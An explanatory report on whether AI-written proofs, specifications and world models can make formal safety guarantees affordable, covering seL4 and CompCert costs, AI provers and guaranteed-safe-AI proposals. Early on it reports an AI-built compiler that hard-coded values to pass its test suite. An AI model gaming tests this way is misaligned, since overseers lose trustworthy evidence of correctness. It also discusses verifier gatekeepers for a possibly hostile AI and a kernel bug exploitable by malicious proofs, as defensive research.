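# Will AI-automated proving and modelling make safety guarantees affordable in time?

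## What is the bet that AI will make safety guarantees affordable?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, with a machine checking the proof. Engineers use it where a failure would do great damage, such as in chip designs, cryptographic code and the core of an operating system. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody ran, a proof covers every case the requirement describes. But the work has always been slow and specialised, and most software has gone without it. Some AI safety researchers now argue that AI will remove this obstacle by writing the proofs, and much of what they depend on, cheaply enough that society can demand guarantees for powerful AI and the infrastructure around it.

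A tiny example holds most of what a newcomer needs. Take a function that receives two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger one. Call the result r. The specification, which is the requirement itself written in a formal language, has three clauses:

- r ≥ a
- r ≥ b
- r = a or r = b

The last clause is necessary, though it looks redundant. Without it, a function that returned |a| + |b| would also meet the specification, since that sum is never smaller than either number. The proof would succeed, but the function would be useless. A proof shows only that the program meets the specification, so whoever writes the specification has to make sure it describes the right behaviour.

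The obvious program returns a if a ≥ b, and b otherwise. Its proof has the same two cases. If a ≥ b, then r is a, and all three clauses hold. Otherwise, r is b, which is greater than a, and all three hold again. These two cases cover every pair of numbers because the argument doesn't depend on the values of a and b.

Now suppose a programmer subtracts b from a and returns a if the difference is positive, b if it isn't. The two programs agree in ordinary arithmetic, but not on a machine that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, where results above 2,147,483,647 typically wrap round to negative numbers. Given 2 billion and minus 2 billion, the program computes the difference as −294,967,296 and returns minus 2 billion as the larger number. A tester who tries 3 and 5, or −7 and 7, sees nothing wrong. Testing all of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs would take some 585 years at a billion tests a second.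 An attempted proof fails at once, because it needs the step "the difference is positive exactly when a is greater", which is false for 32-bit numbers.

Testing falls further short of proof when the programmer is an AI that aims to pass the tests. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) describes a C compiler, built by Anthropic with parallel AI agents, that contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. De Moura has a stake as the chief architect of Lean, a system for writing proofs, but he is right that a strong enough optimiser can overfit to any fixed set of tests, while a proof covers all inputs.

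### Finding a proof and checking one

People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. A proof assistant contains a lot of code for building proofs, and almost none of it needs to be trustworthy. According to the Rocq manual, the user's commands build a complete formal object, the proof term, and a small separate program called the kernel checks that object against the statement. If the kernel is correct, bugs elsewhere can waste the user's time but can't make the assistant accept a false statement as a theorem.

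Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. In *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2023) give the example of Metamath, a proof system whose checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. If a prover faces ten plausible moves at every step, a 30-step proof is one among 10³⁰ sequences, but the checker reads only 30 steps. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

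So the effort goes into proof search, the work of finding a proof for a given statement. AI has done well on this kind of problem before, for instance in chess and Go. Tegmark and Omohundro add that language models in particular should help, because they can pick up from human writing an informal sense of how an argument ought to go. Choosing good lemmas, the intermediate statements that break a proof into shorter searches, takes that sense. If each step offers two choices, a search for a 100-step proof in one piece faces 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, about 10³⁰. A good lemma in the middle splits it into two searches of 2⁵⁰ each, about 2 × 10¹⁵ in all.

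The asymmetry also means that nobody has to trust whoever found the proof. When a language model invents a false lemma, the kernel rejects the step and the model has to try again. This is why the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best applications for language models, even though making things up is a serious fault in almost every other use. Tegmark and Omohundro apply the same reasoning to a hostile AI. Their rule is that an AI may write the code and the proof but never the proof-checker.

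Following that rule takes some care. Lean's developers, in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, put unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases they recommend that a person write the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the AI's proof inside a sandbox, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the file and not a lookalike. Several things still rest on trust:

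- the logic of Lean,
- the comparator tool and its sandbox,
- the absence of a bug that affects all the checkers at once,
- the statement in the trusted file.

A guarantee's trusted base is everything it relies on without proof, including assumptions about hardware and surroundings. Even a small trusted base can contain errors. The Lean Language Reference describes a kernel bug, fixed in 2026, that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, even under comparator. But one repair to a kernel serves everyone who uses it, whereas each project has to catch the mistakes in its own specifications.

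### Two proposals that rest on the asymmetry

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a safeguard that usually holds isn't enough if a superintelligent system, or a person who commands one, is looking for a way round it, so they want harm to be provably impossible. They propose that the only powerful AI anyone deploys should be proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis for software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will respect stated rules. To produce such code, someone must discover the algorithm, write the specification, write the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to do all of this except the specification, which humans would write with AI assistance.

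Hardware would then enforce the guarantees. Computer chips would run only code that came with a valid proof, and DNA synthesis machines would operate only with a proof of safety. The first things to protect would be nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. More controversially, by the proponents' own account, the finished systems would mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to prove things about. AI tools would instead turn what a neural network had learned into ordinary code.

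They call this the only path to controllable AI, and their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion. It puts no limit on the length of the proof, so a system could be perfectly safe even if its proof were too long for anyone to find. The theorem also applies only to models of the theory somebody wrote down. If that theory leaves out a way in which a chip can leak or a guard can be bribed, the harm can still happen even though the proof is valid.

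In 2024 seventeen researchers, including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the two who wrote the 2023 paper, generalised the idea and called it guaranteed safe AI. Such a guarantee has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee is quantitative, so it can bound the probability of harm when harm isn't impossible.

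Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. The world model describes the lines, generators, weather and customers, and the uncertainty about each. The specification might require that the chance of a blackout in any year stay below one in ten thousand. The verifier certifies that the AI system keeps to that limit, provided the grid behaves as the model describes.

That proviso matters a great deal, as the subtraction program shows. The program is correct in a model where whole numbers have no upper limit, and a kernel will rightly accept the proof. The same program fails on a 32-bit machine. The error is in the model of the machine, not in the proof or the specification.

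### Four premises

Neither proposal could get far at the old price of proof. Kleppmann's example is seL4, a verified operating-system core of 8,700 lines of C code that took 20 person-years to prove correct. Both proposals therefore depend on AI to bring the cost down, and the bet comes apart into four premises:

1. AI automates proof search, so that finding the proof takes little or no expert labour.
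2. AI writes specifications, or helps people to validate the ones they write.
3. AI builds world models that are adequate for a guarantee to rest on.
4. The total cost of a guarantee falls faster than unverified systems spread.

The premise about proof search has the most backing. Kleppmann noted in December 2025 that a human specialist still had to guide the AI, but he expected full automation within a few years. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, has already acted on a similar expectation. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which set out in 2024 to put AI to work under mathematical guarantees, moved £18 million earmarked for training specialised AI into tools instead. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the needed skills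 by default.

Opinion on specifications is more guarded. Kleppmann thinks that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI can translate between formal and ordinary language with a manageable risk of losing subtleties. For some software, de Moura describes a shortcut in which people and AI write a slow program that is obviously correct, then AI writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent. He also concedes that a specification for a medical device or a voting system encodes values, and the slow program doesn't help decide whose values those should be. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she wrote in May 2026 as the programme's new director, Nora Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

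World models are the most speculative part of the bet. Ammann's programme aims for a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks, which she presents as a long-term technical bet. Critics doubt that anyone can model the open world well enough for a guarantee to mean much.

The premise about total cost sets a deadline for the others, and strong advocates of verification report that verification is currently behind. Ammann writes that the ability to verify software has not kept pace with the ability of AI agents to write it. De Moura describes a gap that widens as AI speeds up production, and he cites reports from Google and Microsoft that AI generates 25–30% of their new code. Both have an interest in saying so, since Ammann funds verification tools and de Moura builds them. Still, a widening gap is some evidence against the bet, which needs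 the gap to close.

The premises can fail separately. In one experiment, which *Who watches the watchers* describes, proof search worked but left gaps in the guarantee. Ten AI agents built a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved things about it. A tester then ran the program 105 million times with help from Anthropic's model Claude. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports no memory errors in the program's own code, but two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in a part that had no specification, and the other was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

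A compression library also needs only a modest world model, a description of the machine it runs on, while an electricity grid needs a much larger one. The bet could therefore succeed for software and fail for systems that act in the physical world, or succeed for both a decade too late.

### What "affordable" and "in time" mean

A guarantee is affordable when it costs less than the loss it prevents. The cost includes the specification, the world model, the proof and the upkeep of all three as the system changes. The loss prevented is the size of the possible loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. In symbols, a guarantee is affordable when

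C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where C is its cost, L the loss from a failure, and p₀ and p₁ the probabilities of that failure without and with the guarantee. Suppose a failure would cost £50 million, and that a guarantee cuts its probability over the system's lifetime from 2% to 0.5%. The remaining half a per cent is there because the specification or the world model may be wrong. The guarantee is then worth up to £750,000. At £2 million nobody sensible buys it, and if AI brings the price down to £200,000 it's a bargain. Better specifications and world models help from the other side, by lowering p₁.

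Whether a guarantee is bought also depends on who bears the loss. Kleppmann observes that for most systems the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them, and that users, not the developer, pay for the bugs. If the developer in the example bears a tenth of the loss, the guarantee is worth £75,000 to the developer and £750,000 to everyone together, so at £200,000 the developer won't buy it unless a law or a customer requires it. The largest risks could justify far more spending. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether provable safety would be worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion when human survival is at stake, in a world economy of about $105 trillion. By that reasoning, almost any guarantee is affordable if it really lowers the probability of catastrophe, but a proof that relies on a bad world model may lower it very little.

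A guarantee comes in time if it is available before the systems that need it are in wide use. Both dates can move, and they differ between kinds of system. Verified code for a firewall might arrive before most firewalls contain AI-written code, but a guarantee for a general-purpose AI agent would already be late, because companies have deployed such agents widely.

Faster AI progress brings forward both the date when AI can supply the proving skills and the date when the guarantees are needed. In November 2025 Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. This made him more confident that AI would supply those skills, but also persuaded him that the programme had to make an impact sooner. The programme originally planned to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", a system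 that checks the AI's actions against a specification. By May 2026 Ammann judged timely international agreement on that less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first.

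## What did a formal guarantee cost before AI, and what was the money spent on?

The best-documented cost of a formal guarantee before AI is that of seL4, the operating-system core behind Kleppmann's figure of 20 person-years. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that the part of the operating system with unlimited access to the hardware is kept so small that even device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. A bug in this code can expose everything that runs on top of it, so it is a sensible thing to prove correct. In July 2009, a team at the research organisation NICTA and the University of New South Wales in Sydney finished proving seL4's C code correct in Isabelle.

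The "twenty years" that some press reports give for the seL4 proof refers to person-years of labour. The work began in April 2005 and took a little over four years. It produced about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries and generated proofs, for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts only 7,500 of the lines of C as verified. The rest is start-up code, and the proof also leaves out 600 lines of assembly code.

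### What the team proved

The seL4 team proved refinement, which means that the detailed code behaves as an abstract description specifies. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes three layers. The abstract specification gives the effect of each request that a program can make of seL4, but not how seL4 carries it out. The executable specification, which a tool translated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The bottom layer is the C code.

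The scheduler, for example, chooses which thread (a strand of a running program) runs next. The abstract specification lets it pick any ready thread, or none. The executable specification requires it to search a queue for each priority level, highest first. The C code does this search with pointers and machine words.

To connect two layers, the team defined a relation R that pairs each state of the detailed layer with the abstract states it represents. Suppose R pairs s with σ, and the detailed layer can move from s to s′. The proof must show that the abstract layer can move from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. If that holds for every possible move, R still pairs the two layers' states after a run of any length. The model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can reach, so the result covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. The team proved one refinement from the executable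 specification to the abstract one and another from the C code to the executable specification, then combined them into a single theorem.

### Where the person-years went

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the full account:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and building seL4 (Haskell prototype and C code) | 2.2 |
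| Reusable tools, libraries and a formal model of the C language | 9 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Executable specification | 0.2 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |

The two specifications together took half a person-year, about 2% of the verification effort. This figure understates the work of getting them right, because the team also debugged them during the proof. While proving the upper refinement, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, and about half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design.

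The upper refinement is by far the largest item specific to seL4, and 80% of that effort, more than six person-years, was spent on invariants. An invariant is a condition that holds at every step of a program's run, or in seL4's case before and after every request. For example, seL4 keeps lists of threads in which each entry points to the next and previous ones, and an invariant states that these pointers agree. This is easy to state, but any code that writes to memory could break it, so the team had to prove that no operation in seL4 does.

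Other invariants justify shortcuts. Before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing in the system still refers to the old contents. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the code makes one quick pointer comparison. The team needed a chain of invariants to show that this comparison is enough. The proof used over 150 invariants, many of which depended on one another. A UCLA project in the late 1970s also found that reasoning about invariants dominated the proof effort. It completed 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs for a secure version of Unix in five person-years.

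The published figure doesn't separate the time people spent thinking of invariants from the time they spent proving them. That matters for the bet, because coming up with an invariant worth proving is a different task from proving a given one.

Klein and colleagues put the total cost at $362 per line of code, or about $3 million. They forecast that a second microkernel built with their method would need six person-years of proof instead of 20, because the tools now exist and the team has learned the method. Including design and coding, it would cost $127 a line.

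Comparisons with ordinary software depend on which of these totals one uses. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of verification at about five times that of good conventional engineering. That fits the 22.7 person-years spent, against the four that a standard costing tool predicts for a system of this size. The forecast for a repeat is only twice the tool's prediction. microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, compares seL4 with a real system, the unverified Pistachio microkernel, and puts Pistachio's cost at a half to a third of seL4's. The 2009 paper's figure for conventional high-level security certification, $10,000 a line or $87 million for seL4, should not be used for comparison, because the 2014 paper corrects this "embarrassing typo" to $1,000 a line.

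By the earlier test, a guarantee must cost less than the loss it prevents. The per-line figure implies about $139,000 per person-year, so the proof cost some $2.8 million. If a guarantee cuts the probability of failure from 2% to 0.5%, as in the earlier example, it is worth that price only where a failure would cost more than about $190 million. At six person-years, the threshold falls to about $55 million. Few pieces of software could cause a loss of even that much, and the work also required scarce experts. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide.

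### Why some systems were cheaper

CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates C into the instructions a processor runs. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy proved in Rocq that the translation preserves meaning, so safety properties proved about the C program also hold for the compiled one. Fisher and colleagues compared CompCert's cost with that of other verified systems. The seL4 row in the table below uses the 2009 figures because Fisher and colleagues pair a later, much larger count of proof lines with an effort total that excludes the tools.

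| System | Size | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 8,700 lines of code, 200,000 of proof | 20 |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines, code and proof together | 3 |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 lines, code and proof together | under 5 |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 lines of code, 10,000 of proof | under 2 |

By 2011 CompCert had grown to 50,000 lines and taken four person-years of work (Leroy 2011, *Verifying a compiler*). That is a fifth of the effort spent on seL4, for a compiler that went on to commercial use. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, a correct compiler is easier to specify than a correct microkernel, because its output must simply behave as the input prescribes. Second, a compiler works as a series of separate passes, more than ten in CompCert, and each pass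 can have its own proof, whereas the parts of a microkernel all touch the same data. The low figures for the other three systems should be discounted somewhat, because those systems were research prototypes.

All these prices are for code that people wrote with the proof in mind. The seL4 programmers gave up several ordinary features of C, such as jumping to an arbitrary point in a function, because those features made the proofs harder. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code at all, since the verifier has to work out from the code what it was intended to do.

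### How effort grows with size

The two refinement proofs of seL4 run to about 165,000 lines and took 11 person-years, or about 15,000 lines per person-year. CompCert's 42,000 lines took three person-years, or 14,000 lines per person-year. The labour per line was almost the same, so the difference in cost came from the number of lines each system needed.

The seL4 group studied proof effort systematically. In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) examined nine projects connected with seL4 and found that person-weeks rose linearly with lines of proof, both across projects and for individuals. A manager can use this to estimate effort only once the length of the proof is known. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) therefore looked for a measure available earlier, in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*.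 They analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and the two largest software verifications in a public archive of Isabelle work, and found that the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proves.

Together, the two results mean that a statement twice as large takes about four times the labour. If a statement can be split into two independent halves, each half takes about a quarter of the labour, so proving both takes about half.

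A system twice as large may cost four times as much to verify, but none of the studies measured whole systems of different sizes, and nearly all the data come from one group working in one proof assistant. An earlier result, listed in Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, makes the fourfold figure more plausible, since the size of seL4's specifications tracked the size of its code closely. seL4's structure is also some reason to expect faster-than-proportional growth, because new code brings new invariants, which all the old code must preserve too. CompCert is a reason to think that a modular design can avoid much of that extra growth.

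### What the guarantees left out

The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. The team later spent two more person-years building an automatic check that the compiled program matches the C code, so the proof no longer had to assume a correct compiler. The other assumptions remained. In 2017 Klein and colleagues listed what the hardware model still omitted, including caches and the table where the processor stores recent address translations.

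The model also doesn't represent time, so the proof can't rule out a timing side channel, in which an attacker works out a secret from how long an operation takes. For systems that must respond within a deadline, the team ran a separate analysis of the compiled program, working out some of the analysis's inputs by hand. At first it gave worst-case delays of around a second, which the earlier correctness proofs had not ruled out. After a redesign, the bound for the slowest request fell to 436 microseconds, compared with 81 microseconds in measurements.

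Refinement also doesn't show that the abstract specification is the right one. The team partly addressed this by proving security properties of the specification itself, for instance that no program can change data without permission. This took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimates is a tenth of what the same proof would have taken directly on the C code. All the security proofs together took about four person-years.

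The bugs later found in CompCert were outside what its proof covered, in an unverified part of the compiler and in the model of the hardware. Researchers found them by testing C compilers with random programs. In 2011 they reported 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. Six years of processor time turned up no wrong translations in the verified middle of CompCert, though every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part.

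The hardest practical test was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. At the start, professional attackers had six weeks with the source code and documents of each vehicle. They found serious weaknesses in all of them, and could take over a quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out memory errors, and proved, among other things, that it drops any unauthenticated message. The attackers tried for another six weeks and couldn't break in.

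The next round included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two people. Each vehicle's mission computer ran seL4 with two compartments, one for the critical software and the other for Linux and an unverified camera application. This time the attackers started with full control of the Linux compartment. They destroyed the camera application, in one test while the quadcopter was flying, but couldn't escape the compartment or disturb the flight.

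Fisher and colleagues, who include DARPA staff, conclude that a small verified core can protect a system full of unverified code. The tests support this only for the attacks their rules allowed, which excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware. Jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. Klein and colleagues note that a failed attack doesn't prove security but is evidence that the assumptions were realistic.

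### What it cost to keep the proof valid

A proof applies to one version of the code. After each change, the seL4 team's computers recheck every proof automatically, and people repair the ones that fail. Small optimisations that took a day to write took one person two or three days to verify. A new request that combined a few existing ones took a day to build and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces enlarged the Haskell prototype by 37%. Building them took several person-months, and re-verification took one and a half to two person-years.

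The number of lines changed is a poor guide to the effort of re-verification. One change, to speed up calls between programs, affected less than 5% of the code but took a person-year to re-verify, 17% of the original proof effort. It introduced single-use permissions that seL4 creates on the fly, which broke invariants about how permissions are created and removed. A redesign of the scheduler took nine person-months. In return, the team no longer had to fix bugs in the verified code. The proof of the C code had already exposed 144 bugs, while testing and use by students had found 16.

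The team was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications by 2014 and more than 600,000 by 2017. The verified version was also slower than the best available one. In 2014 its fast route for passing messages between programs took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for an unverified version. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but it wasn't clear that anyone would, because the gains from such optimisations were usually small and the code was still changing.

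## How do AI provers work, and what have they proved in mathematics?

Mathematics is the clearest place to see how good AI has become at proof search. Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem says long before anyone proves it, so most of the work is in the proof.

### The loop on one small theorem

In his slides on Lean, de Moura (2025) presents theorem proving as an interactive game with its own "game board", starting with odd numbers. A similar example, the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd, shows how a prover works. A whole number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.

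The prover's opening move unpacks the assumption, which gives it a k with n = 2k + 1. Lean then displays the open goal, meaning what is left to prove:

find m such that (2k + 1)² = 2m + 1

The prover proposes m = 2k² + k and asks Lean to confirm the equation by algebra. Lean multiplies out both sides and returns an error with an unsolved goal:

4k² + 4k + 1 = 4k² + 2k + 1

This is false unless k is 0. The error shows that the right side is short by 2k, so m was too small by k. The prover tries again with m = 2k² + 2k. Both sides now equal 4k² + 4k + 1, so no goal remains, and the kernel checks the finished proof.

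Research-level proofs go through the same loop many thousands of times. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the largest such effort up to August 2026, describes a file that kept failing with the error "Ambiguous term". The AI agent found that two unrelated objects in Mathlib, Lean's main community library of mathematics, are both called Gamma. It fixed the file by using the full name of the one it meant.

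### Learning from the kernel's verdicts

Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof got better at this loop through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system makes attempts and is adjusted towards those that earn a reward. AlphaProof earns a reward when Lean accepts its proof, so nobody has to grade the attempts.

The method needs far more formal statements to practise on than people had written. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team produced them by autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. A version of DeepMind's Gemini model turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs of these statements, Lean checked each attempt, and training made the steps in successful proofs more likely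 next time. A mistranslated problem does little harm here because AlphaProof can still practise on it, but a mistranslation in a safety guarantee could be disastrous.

When AlphaProof works on a very hard problem, it generates many variants of the problem, trains on them, and applies what it has learned to the original, according to Particle News' *Nature publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s verifiable math AI behind IMO silver-level score*.

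In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That score would have earned a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. A year later Aristotle, another prover that works in Lean, reached gold-medal level and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

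### Splitting a theorem into smaller ones

A prover can also learn to choose good lemmas, which shorten the search for a proof. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning to split theorems into subgoals. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DeepSeek-Prover series reached 88.9% on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal problems at the level of school competitions. The paper also shows in detail how such a split works, using a theorem that the mathematician Hao Huang proved in 2019.

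Choose more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Huang's theorem says that at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. On a square, for example, any three of the four corners include one that is next to both of the others. The proof rests on three lemmas about eigenvalues, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions:

- A matrix with a row and a column for every corner, and a suitable 1 or −1 wherever two corners are neighbours, has eigenvalues √n and −√n in equal numbers.
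- If one keeps only the rows and columns of the chosen corners, which are more than half, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is still at least √n.
- That largest eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has.

Together, these lemmas give the theorem. In Lean, an agent can write this last step first, as a proof that imports the three lemmas and a small technical one before anyone has proved them. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. The kernel can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas, and each lemma can then be proved separately.

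### Many agents working on one graph

If agents split the lemmas too, they produce a graph in which each statement links to the statements it depends on. Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University, stores such graphs for any number of AI agents to work on. An agent picks an open statement and proves, splits or disproves it. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so proofs that different agents wrote separately are sure to fit together. The platform marks a theorem as proved once every lemma under it has a proof.

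Being able to disprove a lemma matters because an agent could otherwise work indefinitely on trying to prove a false one. On the cube theorem, one agent based a proof sketch on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma was then proved.

Peng also works at Anthropic, and in August 2026 he used the platform to have Claude formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Claude's early attempts had failed. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. With Prove2Me, dozens of agents could see from the graph what was left to do and search descriptions of what others had already proved.

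The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, though not always well. On the last day, one agent passed a false lemma after arguing that one case was fine, and another agent found a counterexample by computing that case. The failures and revisions took little time compared with the time saved. The agents' plan had estimated "weeks" for one step that took two hours and sixteen minutes.

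### Turning known proofs into Lean

Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so the agents didn't have to discover it. But a formal proof has to spell out the steps that a human author skips, and much of the background that a research paper cites doesn't yet exist in Lean. In 2005 the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week, a rule of thumb that Cook recalls in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*.

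Large projects therefore relied on volunteers and a "blueprint", which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of every statement in a proof and how they depend on one another. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend would each take one statement to prove. A project to formalize a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze took about eighteen months. At Imperial College London, Kevin Buzzard leads a five-year project on Fermat's Last Theorem that, in its present phase, assumes some deep results from the 1980s.

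Claude took eleven days, from 7 to 17 August, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and otherwise gave only encouragement and remarks about priorities. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work, following a published exposition of Wiles's argument and adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and another human one. Buzzard called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and concluded that others can build on AI-written proofs.

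Anthropic reports that an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 produced about six billion output tokens (fragments of words), but it gives no cost in dollars. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News multiplied the token count by Fable 5.1's public price of $50 per million and got $300,000, or about $10 per theorem. This estimate is rough at best, because it leaves out the text the model read and Anthropic doesn't pay its own list price.

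Smaller projects have become very cheap. Chen and colleagues compare four that contributors completed on Prove2Me in June and July 2026 with an earlier project in which a different team's agents formalized a 500-page textbook:

| Work formalized | Lines | Days | Agents | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook (earlier project) | 130,000 | 7 | 30,000 | $100,000 |
| Exact matrix completion (research paper) | 81,000 | 16 | 9 | $600 |
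| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 55,000 | 8 | 3 | $400 |
| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 151,000 | 13 | 6 | $400 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (textbook) | 17,000 | 7 | 4 | $200 |

By the 2005 rule of thumb, 500 pages would take 20,000 hours, or about ten person-years, so even the $100,000 project was cheap. The much lower figures below it are subscription fees of about $200 per contributor per month, which may not cover the cost of the computing. The projects also differ in difficulty, and the later ones used stronger models. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of their platform.

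Companies have also formalized whole reference works. In November 2026, the start-up Axiom Math announced a formal version of the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page online reference on algebraic geometry and related fields. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that it came to about 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page, compared with 260 for the combinatorics textbook. Axiom's staff set up a loose hierarchy in which the agents found their own tasks, and one of the company's Lean experts at first coached the agents in what good formal mathematics looks like.

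Such line counts are partly inflated. Two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess its own proof, and Claude found that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations found elsewhere in the project. The famous theorems along the way are proved only in the special cases the argument needs, so they can't be cited as the general results. Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. AI has made proofs like this cheap to produce, but people or AI still have to maintain them, as the seL4 team had to do with theirs.

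### Does the formal statement say what the original says?

As with software specifications, the kernel can't check whether a formal statement is the intended one. Suppose a translator turns a claim into "every odd number that is divisible by 2 is greater than a million". Lean will accept a proof because no odd number is divisible by 2, so the statement has no counterexamples. A translation can also drop a condition or change the meaning. In an audit by Bourigault and colleagues (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, only about 43% of the statements that an AI had formalized and proved were faithful to the original.

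Prove2Me reduces the number of statements that people must check. Before a project opens, its human organiser confirms the main theorem, the definitions it relies on and the main lemmas, one at a time. The agents can then add thousands of intermediate lemmas that no person reads. This is safe for the main theorem, because an odd or useless lemma can't make a false theorem provable.

The organiser can check a Lean statement without being able to read Lean. An AI agent that has not seen the original translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, and the organiser compares the two versions. For a problem of Paul Erdős, the agent noted in its translation that the Lean version required only n < M, and so also covered the case n = 0. A person can then decide whether that case belongs. The agent may miss such details, so the method reduces the risk of a mismatch but doesn't remove it.

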